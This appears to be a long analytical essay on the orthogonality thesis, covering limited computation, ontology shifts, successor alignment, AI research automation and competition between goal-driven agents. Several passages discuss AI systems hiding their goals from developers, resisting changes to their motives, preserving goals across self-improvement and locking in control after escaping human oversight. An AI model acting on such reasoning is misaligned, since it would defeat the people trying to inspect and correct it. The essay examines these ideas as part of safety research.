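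This is probably true, but it restricts the form of the values more than their content. Consistent preferences can favour room 12, room 3 or paperclips. A reply in the Arbital discussion makes much the same point about circular preferences, which even defenders of the thesis don't expect powerful agents to have. Arguments about AI can still use the thesis if it covers only agents without circular preferences.

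Taylor's next argument uses logical induction, a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It runs a betting market in which more and more programs take part, and a theorem prover gradually settles the bets. Some statements are undecidable, meaning the theory can neither prove nor refute them. They resemble values in that further thinking doesn't force everyone to agree on them, since their probabilities can settle at different numbers.

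But these probabilities change as the procedure runs, becoming more consistent with one another. It is also hard to know in advance which statements are undecidable. If an agent used the same procedure to judge how good outcomes are, further thinking would change those judgements too. Taylor concludes that one of the best models of limited reasoning doesn't separate into a part that changes with reflection and a part that doesn't.

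One reader asked whether Arbital's definition already allows for this. If the best way to achieve a goal depends on an undecidable statement, the goal itself is hard to pursue, and the strong form excludes difficulties of that kind. But this exclusion covers only uncertainty about how to achieve a goal, not a change in what the agent considers good. A designer could perhaps prevent such a change by storing the scores where the procedure can't revise them, though the scores would still have to refer to something.

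### When the world model changes

The scores refer to an ontology, the set of things that exist according to the agent's picture of the world. Suppose the courier robot's score gives ten points for reaching "room 12", and the robot then discovers that room 12 is two rooms separated by a folding wall, which people open for meetings. The score hasn't changed, but the improved floor plan has made it unclear whether the robot should get the points for entering either half or only a particular one.

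Geraschenko similarly asked whether a paperclip maximiser would become more relaxed about what counts as a paperclip if it learned that static electricity can hold sheets of paper together.

Translating a utility function is easy when a new theory only adds detail to the old one. Taylor thinks the important changes do more than that, as when relativity replaced Newtonian physics, and she knows of no satisfactory way to translate a utility function across such a change. If she is right, even an explicit and replaceable reward model doesn't guarantee a stable goal, because the world model partly determines what the goal means.

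Another reader thought it too early to give up, since some general algorithm might let an agent move its values from any ontology to any other. Failure to find one is only weak evidence that none exists. A second reader argued that the weak form survives for any consistent utility function over an ontology that closely matches reality, because an arbitrarily intelligent agent could in principle reach it by some path of learning. An agent whose goal uses realistic terms from the beginning has less to translate.

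Taylor adds that simple attempts to separate beliefs from values can fail when an agent has a lot of computation. If a process inside the agent searches through programs, it may find one that pursues its own aims and takes over. The same reader was confident that an agent could design a defence against this, but didn't describe one.

### Brains and evolved minds

Taylor's other example is the human brain, which she doesn't think divides into a belief part and a fixed value part. Its learned evaluations absorb facts about the world. Language also affects what people value, and moral arguments, such as the philosopher Peter Singer's, can change how they act. Byrnes's account of the brain allows for much of this. The innate circuits he describes may be closer to a fixed component, but they don't respond directly to most of what people say they care about.

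*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. The paper describes evolved intelligence as "inherently value-laden" and says paperclip scenarios are highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values.

This is good evidence that evolution doesn't produce factored agents, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't assume that it does. An organism with different needs would have learned different things and could have had different goals, just as entangled with its intelligence. To refute the weak form, one would have to show that some tractable goals could never shape a highly intelligent mind, through evolution or any other process. Taylor accepts that the brain's untidiness doesn't rule out a superintelligence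 with separate values.

### The same choices with different beliefs

Taylor has one more argument, which begins with the fact that we can describe the same agent as having different beliefs and values. Suppose the courier has to cross a courtyard and must decide whether to cover the post. It gives rain and dry weather a probability of 0.5 each, and its utilities are as follows:

| Choice | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
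|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the post | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Leave it uncovered | 2 | 10 | 6 |

The robot covers the post. If we double the weight on rain, the weights become 1 and 0.5, and dividing by their total of 1.5 gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If we also halve every utility in the rain column, covering the post is worth 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 6, or about 4.67, and leaving it uncovered is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 10 = 4. Both figures are two thirds of what they were, so the robot still covers the post.

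The two robots agree for any set of choices, because the factor of 2 in the probability cancels the factor of ½ in the utility. That leaves only the division by 1.5, which affects every option equally. They also still agree if both get the same new evidence, such as a forecast, and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule, because the second robot still gives rain twice the relative weight that the first does.

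However, utilities belong to outcomes, so we can halve the value of what happens in rain only if those outcomes differ from the ones in dry weather. If the outcome of covering the post is "the post arrives dry" in both kinds of weather, it has only one utility, and we can't halve it for rain without also halving it for dry weather.

Taylor uses this duality to argue against the strong form. Hardly anyone thinks that beliefs vary independently of intelligence, since more intelligent agents tend to have more accurate beliefs. If we can move part of an agent's values into its beliefs without changing what it does, values are unlikely to vary independently of intelligence either. She considers this argument weaker than her argument from limited computation, because some beliefs, such as those that no evidence can test, may be independent of intelligence.

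She also points out that Arbital's main thought experiment uses the duality. Most readers find it hard to imagine wanting paperclips for their own sake, but they can imagine believing that aliens will pay for them. As people became more intelligent, they might change their minds about which aliens keep their promises, and their enthusiasm for paperclips would change too.

I think the best reply is that redescribing an agent doesn't show that its goal is hard to build. Describing the courier differently doesn't change the robot's wiring or make it any harder or easier to make. The duality does show that we may not be able to identify an agent's goal from its behaviour alone, much like the results on inferring rewards from behaviour. That is a problem for an observer trying to work out the goal, but it doesn't necessarily make the goal harder for an engineer to build.

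An engineer may also have evidence that favours one description. If the robot has a separate weather model, trained to predict rain accurately over many days, half of which were rainy, that model will give rain a probability of about 0.5. The first set of utilities then fits the robot's internals better. But this method wouldn't settle how to divide beliefs from values where the robot could make no observation that tests the belief.

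Taylor's arguments are stronger against the claim that every agent contains a fixed set of values than against the claim that agents with varied goals can exist. Nobody has measured how closely intelligence and values are linked. She guessed, very roughly, that they are three degrees apart, which is nearly diagonal, while one of her readers suggested 60. She admitted that it isn't clear what such a number would mean. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, accepts her point that beliefs and values don't separate cleanly, but argues that competition also pushes values in a particular direction.

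### From possible to likely

Another objection is that defenders of the thesis prove that something is possible and then treat it as likely. In the Arbital discussion, Geraschenko worried that people defend a true but useless version of the thesis, then rely on a useful but implausible one, perhaps without noticing the switch.

The word "orthogonal" can misleadingly suggest that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. Armstrong's weaker claim, that high intelligence places extremely little constraint on the final goals an agent could have, is also ambiguous. It might mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, or that you can infer almost nothing about an agent's goals from its intelligence. His arguments support the first reading much better than the second. A workshop may be able to build a courier that delivers everything to the broom cupboard, but how many couriers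 go there depends on what customers order and how often the workshop makes mistakes.

Defenders can answer that the thesis was never meant to show what is likely. Armstrong writes that it matters to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Arbital draws two practical conclusions, neither of which gives a probability of failure: it is possible to build a nice AI, and if people try and fail, the AI won't decide to be nice by itself.

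Recent philosophical work often combines the orthogonality thesis with other claims to argue about AI risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the thesis to mean that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. It then adds a second claim, that agents with most possible final goals tend to seek power. Together, the two claims at least suggest a modest conclusion, that people shouldn't be extremely confident before they deploy an agent that it won't seek power. Müller and a colleague describe the thesis as one of two premises in the standard argument for existential risk from AI. The other premise is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control.

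But the charge does fit some informal arguments. In the discussion of *Orthogonality is expensive*, one participant said that introductory accounts often describe a simple AI with a silly goal that becomes far more intelligent and keeps the goal. For that to happen, the goal has to survive the process that makes the AI more intelligent, which doesn't follow from the possibility of an intelligent agent with that goal. If training develops knowledge, habits and goals together, the AI may lose part of its original goal as it becomes more capable. A separate goal component would make the story more plausible.

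Another participant replied that the argument doesn't need the goal to stay the same. On this view, the AI starts with a useful goal and greater intelligence changes it slightly, but so few possible goals are compatible with human life that almost any change would produce an incompatible one. A bad outcome would then be likely even if the agent's architecture allowed only a few kinds of change. This assumes that the range of acceptable goals is that narrow. Developers also select which systems to keep, so the resulting goals aren't random. If progress is slow enough for developers to notice and delete systems that misbehave, they will tend to keep the friendlier ones, unless the others learn to hide their goals.

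### Which versions depend on the component?

In the table below, the component is an explicit reward model that an engineer could replace, and "needed" means that an agent must have one to be highly capable with realistic amounts of computation.

| Version of the thesis | No component needed | Component needed | Component needed but costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: some possible agent pursues each tractable goal | Unaffected, since each goal can have its own design | Unaffected, if some agent's component can hold each goal | Survives unless the cost rules out capable agents for some goals |
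| Strong: the agent involves no difficulty beyond that of its goal | Open, because there is no general recipe for an equally good agent with another goal | Easier to defend, if the component can express every tractable goal | Survives if all goals bear the same cost, but doubtful if some bear more |
| Runtime: one agent can switch between arbitrary goals | Doesn't follow from capability, because a capable agent may lack this ability | Holds for goals that the component can express and the agent knows enough to pursue | Possible, but builders may save computation by limiting the range of goals |
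| Fixed values: the goal stays the same while beliefs improve | Nothing in the design guarantees it | Uncertain, because a new world model can change what the goal refers to | Uncertain for the same reason |
| Likelihood: intelligence tells us little about the goals that real systems will have | Depends on how developers train and select systems | Still depends on which goals developers put into the component, and how accurately | Also depends on which goals developers find worth the cost |

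## What follows from limited compute before an AI can improve itself?

For now, people choose an AI's design, training and compute, and the AI can't redesign itself. During this period, the practical question about orthogonality is which goals people can give a capable agent with the compute they have. Once an AI can design its successors, it also matters whether they keep its goal.

The period before an AI can improve itself may end gradually. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) describes the growing delegation of research work to AI systems as "AI R&D automation". The term "recursive self-improvement" often refers to full automation, with no human intervention. The institute notes that as AI systems do more of the work, each generation has more influence on the next. An AI that writes training data or grading software could therefore influence its successor's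 goals long before anyone would describe it as redesigning itself.

### How much AI research AI systems can do

As of late November 2026, people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79 percent) than at writing code for the software that runs finished models (25 percent).

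OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The researchers responsible for the first stage of training said that people came up with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Some of them said they developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

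Independent analysts have reached different conclusions. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output at Anthropic, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with him.

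In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15 percent of that technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covered only one technique. Its result is compatible with Kwa's estimate, because an agent can save researchers a lot of coding without producing good ideas of its own.

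Another experiment came closer to literal self-modification. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that researchers at six US universities gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, some graded mathematics answers and a way to test changes. In the best session, the model raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. It submitted only three edits in eight sessions, and each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. The newspaper found no independent replication.

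In this experiment, the researchers chose the measure of success, which covered only mathematics. The model could improve its score without any information about its own goals or whether an edit would preserve them.

### From unlimited to affordable computation

The clearest proofs that an agent can have any goal concern agents with practically unlimited computation. The simplest of these agents scores every possible policy, so it does the same amount of work whatever its goal is. Similarly, the planning courier searches all 64 three-move sequences whether its goal is room 12 or room 3. An agent with limited compute has to skip nearly all its options, and which ones it can safely skip depends on its goal. Proofs about exhaustive search are therefore little help in working out which goals take a lot of compute to pursue when an agent can't check every option.

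Arbital reports that the more sophisticated agents that can reason about themselves take doubly exponential computing time, which makes them just as impractical. If a statement of size *n* takes 2^(2ⁿ) steps, a computer that can perform 10²⁵ steps can handle statements of size 6, but a computer a trillion times as powerful still can't handle size 7. Faster hardware won't make such an agent practical, so someone would have to find a different algorithm.

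Arbital's entry puts the burden of proof on the critic. Someone who claims that every AI will end up valuing all sapient life must believe that researchers can find an efficient version of the algorithm for identifying policies that protect sapient life, but not for identifying those that produce the most paperclips. Each time researchers find a more efficient version that still accepts any goal, the critic has to retreat to a narrower claim.

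This is a good reply to that particular critic, because many ways of saving computation, such as a faster theorem prover or a more compact floor plan, help agents with very different goals.

But other savings do depend on the goal. A trained policy avoids search only for the goals it has learned, as Millidge emphasises in the argument about compute. Shortening the lists of numbers in forward-backward representations also saves compute, but it can make the predicted values very inaccurate for some rewards and not for others. The weak form of the thesis survives because it allows a different design for every goal. To refute it, a critic would have to show that, for some tractable goal, every design within the compute limit fails, and I know of no such proof.

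Goals also differ in how easily a training process can measure success. A sensor at the door can detect that the courier has reached room 12, but no sensor can detect whether the post has made the staff better informed. If somebody could define the second goal precisely, an agent with unlimited computation could check it by simulating the staff. An agent with limited computation would have to learn from examples that somebody has scored.

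According to Arbital, Paul Christiano has a related worry that only some tractable goals may be able to remain stable in powerful agents with limited computation, for instance because developers can adequately supervise only direct functions of sensory data. He doesn't consider this the most likely outcome, but he gives it significant probability. The goals that can't remain stable might include human-friendly ones, so a failure of the orthogonality thesis could be bad for people.

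The defender of the orthogonality thesis also has a burden of proof. The claim that the reduction works equally well for every tractable goal is as sweeping as the critic's claim, and the entry doesn't describe a complete reduction for even one goal.

### Three ways a goal could cost efficiency

In their exchange under the entry, Yudkowsky would accept 95 percent efficiency, while Christiano wanted the gap to vanish as systems improve. Christiano thought 99 percent confidence in the thesis was far too high even if it required only 50 percent efficiency, though he would call that version "very likely". He pointed out that the thesis covers every goal, and he thought it was more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips.

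He suggested three ways in which a goal might make an agent less efficient. One is internal competition. A powerful agent may contain many processes, some of which become good at spreading within the agent instead of serving its goal, and suppressing them takes constant effort. An agent that only wants to expand its influence might save some of that effort and let competition shape its character.

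An agent might also lose efficiency if the most useful algorithms work by optimising what the agent senses, much as reinforcement learning optimises a reward signal. Redirecting such an algorithm towards something in the outside world might use up a constant fraction of the agent's resources. Even a small loss of this kind would fail Christiano's standard, because it would never shrink.

Goals also take up space. Christiano imagines a system that devotes one billionth of its storage to its goal. On average, any piece of the system smaller than a billion bits contains less than one bit of information about the goal, so the goal can hardly guide what that piece does. The small parts would have to be useful for any goal, and it may be impossible to direct such generic parts towards an arbitrary goal. An agent could save space with an indirect goal, such as "whatever is written in the envelope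 over there", but even that may take more space than the simplest goals.

An agent with a separate reward model is more exposed to this last problem than one with only a learned policy. The planning courier keeps its goal in one small place and has to consult it repeatedly. A policy can spread information about the goal across all its parts, but changing the goal may then require retraining all of them.

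Christiano didn't put much weight on these particular examples. He thought it more important that nobody really understands what such systems would be like.

### What a five percent loss does to a race

Yudkowsky asked whether being 95 percent efficient would put an agent with human values at a serious disadvantage. Christiano answered with a toy model in which two projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world. Productivity varies randomly, and its natural logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of ln 2 (about 0.693), so one standard deviation is a factor of two in productivity.

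A 5 percent disadvantage lowers the average logarithm by 0.051. If the two projects vary independently, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.693, or about 0.98. The weaker project therefore wins with probability

Φ(−0.051 / 0.98) ≈ 0.48,

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Without the disadvantage, it would win half the time.

The result depends on how much luck is involved and how large the disadvantage is:

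| Assumptions | Weaker project's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 5% disadvantage, productivity varies by a factor of 2 | 48% |
| 5% disadvantage, productivity varies by a factor of 1.1 | 35% |
| 5% disadvantage, factor of 2, luck averages out over 100 independent rounds | 30% |
| 90% disadvantage, factor of 2, one round | 1% |

More competitors also increase the relative loss. In a race between ten projects, a 5 percent disadvantage lowers one project's chance of winning from 10 percent to about 8.9 percent, a relative loss of 11 percent instead of 4 percent.

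Christiano concluded that the inefficiency would be regrettable but far from catastrophic. Given his other views, he estimated the loss at perhaps tenths of a percent, and hoped that a little coordination between the projects could avoid it. He worried more that people would call an approach 10 percent as effective as its rival when the true figure was 0.0001 percent.

The toy model is most relevant while people do the research, because it treats the disadvantage as fixed. If AIs improve themselves, a less efficient agent may also improve more slowly. Suppose one agent doubles its ability ten times while a rival that improves 5 percent more slowly doubles its ability 9.5 times. The rival ends up with 2^9.5 / 2^10, or about 71 percent, of the first agent's ability. A small disadvantage that developers could easily accept today might therefore matter much more once AIs improve themselves.

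### Passing a goal to a successor

While people choose the design, an AI's present goal may have little influence on the next version. An AI that chose its own successor could use its present goal to choose among candidates. By the argument from reflective stability, it would usually reject a candidate with a different goal, as Gandhi refuses the pill. A paperclip maximiser choosing new code for itself would only need to estimate how many paperclips would result from running the code.

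The same reasoning doesn't make uncertain beliefs permanent. An agent that thinks the sky is probably green would expect a future self who thinks it blue to be wrong, but it can still expect to do better by looking at the sky and changing its belief if necessary. It has no similar reason to let a sensor reading determine whether it should want paperclips, because it doesn't expect that to produce more paperclips.

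The planning courier could test a successor by running the candidate through its floor plan, adding up the points with its written rule, and rejecting any candidate that scored worse than the current robot.

The policy-only courier has no written rule to apply. Its training in the corridor fits "go to room 12" and "go to the eastern end" equally well. In a building where room 12 is in the west, a successor built for one of these goals would fail at the other, so the courier would first have to find out what its goal is. It could study its own weights or run copies of itself in thousands of simulated buildings, which gives it an advantage over somebody who only watches it work. It might still find that it heads for room 12 in some buildings and the eastern end in others, and that nothing determines which goal is the "real" one.

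An explicit goal doesn't guarantee a safe handover either. The planning courier has to predict how a more capable robot will behave, and a successor with a better world model may interpret "room 12" differently.

An agent that insists on proof also faces a logical difficulty. Suppose the courier will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions are good, and the successor will act only when it has proved that its action is good. To trust the successor, the courier must show that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the courier must in effect show that whatever it proves itself is true. Löb's theorem, from 1955, implies that a consistent system of ordinary arithmetic can't do this in general. If such a system proves "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can already prove *P*. If it could prove this conditional for every statement,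 it could therefore prove every statement, including false ones.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in 2013. The courier could avoid it by building successors with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Researchers call agents that can approve successors like themselves "tiling agents", because the same pattern repeats. This work led to the agents with doubly exponential computing time, which could reason about themselves, keep their preferences and deal with uncertainty about mathematics. Their designers could choose any utility function.

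This is evidence that self-reflection doesn't force an agent towards one particular goal. But these agents have an explicit utility function and vast computation, so they are weak evidence about whether a trained network with an implicit goal would keep it.

The strong form of the orthogonality thesis partly depends on the answer. Arbital's entry says that special difficulties in building a successor with the same goal would count against the thesis if they arose for every goal except kindness to sapient life. Defenders therefore can't dismiss such difficulties as separate from the difficulty of achieving the goal.

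### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that many AIs would have good reason not to improve themselves. If a more capable AI with different goals is dangerous to people, it is also dangerous to the AI that creates it. This argument challenges the assumption, which people often make, that an AI would improve itself if it could because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

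Salib, a law professor, imagines an AI whose training rewards it for making paperclips but which learns to value bending metal into the right shape. The AI uses the same reward to train a more capable successor, which discovers that casting paperclips is faster and learns to value casting. The successor does better on the training reward but is a failure by the first AI's standard.

The first AI could easily copy the reward function, since programmers wrote it and it is in a known place. Its own learned goal would be harder to copy, because current training methods scatter that goal across billions of parameters. The AI would first have to interpret those parameters, which people haven't managed to do. Salib concludes that an AI would find it about as hard to align a successor as people do.

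An AI could improve without new training by making exact copies of itself or running on faster hardware. But if it values only the metal that it bends itself, every copy is a competitor. Salib considers faster hardware a limited and relatively low-risk improvement.

Salib's prediction depends on the order in which an AI becomes able to improve itself, to recognise the danger of doing so and to align its successors. If it can align its successors before it recognises the danger, it never has a reason to pause. If it recognises the danger first, it should stop improving itself until it has solved alignment. Salib expects recognising the danger to be easiest and alignment hardest, so he predicts that progress would stall at about human level for a time if the decision were up to the AIs.

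An explicit goal would weaken this argument. An agent that could locate its goal could give it to a successor, though it would still have to check that the successor learned to pursue it. A separate reward model might therefore make an AI easier for people to inspect, but also give it less reason to avoid improving itself.

The forum post *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* makes a similar argument, and readers raised several objections. An AI with a simple utility function might preserve it fairly easily, and could perhaps prove that some better algorithms were safe by its own standards. Running faster or on more processors would hardly raise the problem. Developers may also have AIs do the work of improving AI, whatever the AIs would choose.

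The point about developers seems strongest for the near future. AI systems already help build their successors because people ask them to. Salib also assumes that the AI judges successors by its own goal. A capable policy that doesn't rank outcomes might write its successor's code as readily as any other program.

Many people who worry about advanced AI still build it, which suggests that recognising a danger isn't always enough to make people stop. Salib attributes this to competition and argues that AIs may be better than people at cooperating to avoid it.

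### Would competition eliminate narrow goals?

If AIs do improve themselves and compete, some goals may survive better than others. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that the winners will tend to value intelligence and keeping their options open, an idea that comes from the philosopher Nick Land. Its author accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't make an agent moral, and doesn't expect the winners to be kind to people.

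According to the post, a narrow goal carries a compute penalty. To keep its goal and win, a paperclip maximiser would have to:

- learn enough science and strategy to defeat its rivals;
- keep its concept of a paperclip coherent as its picture of the world changes;
- continue to treat paperclips as its final goal after learning that the goal was an accident of training;
- resist changes that would make its motives more adaptive;
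- defend itself against agents that pursue general capability directly.

Not all of these disadvantages are specific to a narrow goal, since the rivals also have to learn science and strategy. One commenter pointed out that learning where a goal came from needn't weaken it, since people know that evolution produced their values and still care about them.

Keeping the concept of a paperclip coherent could more plausibly handicap an agent, but the post doesn't estimate by how much. If it made the agent 5 percent less productive, Christiano's model would still give that agent a 48 percent chance of winning a single contest. The selection argument needs a larger handicap or many rounds of competition.

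A paperclip maximiser could also do science and gather resources to make more paperclips later. The author accepts this but replies that competition tests whether an agent's motives survive reflection and unexpected events, not only whether they produce useful behaviour for a while.

The author considers lock-in the most serious objection. A narrow agent might need to win only once, because it could then prevent any rival from developing. The author replies that permanent control would require great intelligence, because the agent would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and control its own descendants. In the comments, the author compares such an agent to the British Empire, which was inventive at its height but later stagnated and broke up.

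This may show that a dominant agent would need to remain intelligent, but not that it would have to value intelligence for its own sake. An agent could maintain its defences for billions of years because it wanted paperclips. The comparison with empires is also imperfect, since no empire could copy its rulers exactly or inspect their motives.

Another reader doubted that competition always favours intelligence, since ants are very successful. If small programs could easily copy themselves and take useful mechanisms from one another, competition might favour huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents. The author answered that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt.

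Several critics thought the post disputed the wrong claim. One argued that both forms of the thesis concern what a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build, and that nobody should expect every goal to be equally likely to emerge from competition. Those defending the post replied that many people read the thesis more broadly. In one small poll, 14 of 16 respondents took it to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. The post reasonably challenges that broader reading, but it does not refute the claim about possible designs.

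For now, developers do most of the selecting, and they generally keep systems that are useful to them or their customers. A courier that valued its own intelligence would have no obvious advantage over one that just delivered the post. The author names some findings that would count against the selection argument, including evidence that capable models keep their literal training targets when their picture of the world changes greatly. Before AIs can improve themselves, researchers could test this by training an agent on a narrow target, teaching it a very different way of describing the world, and seeing what it then pursues.
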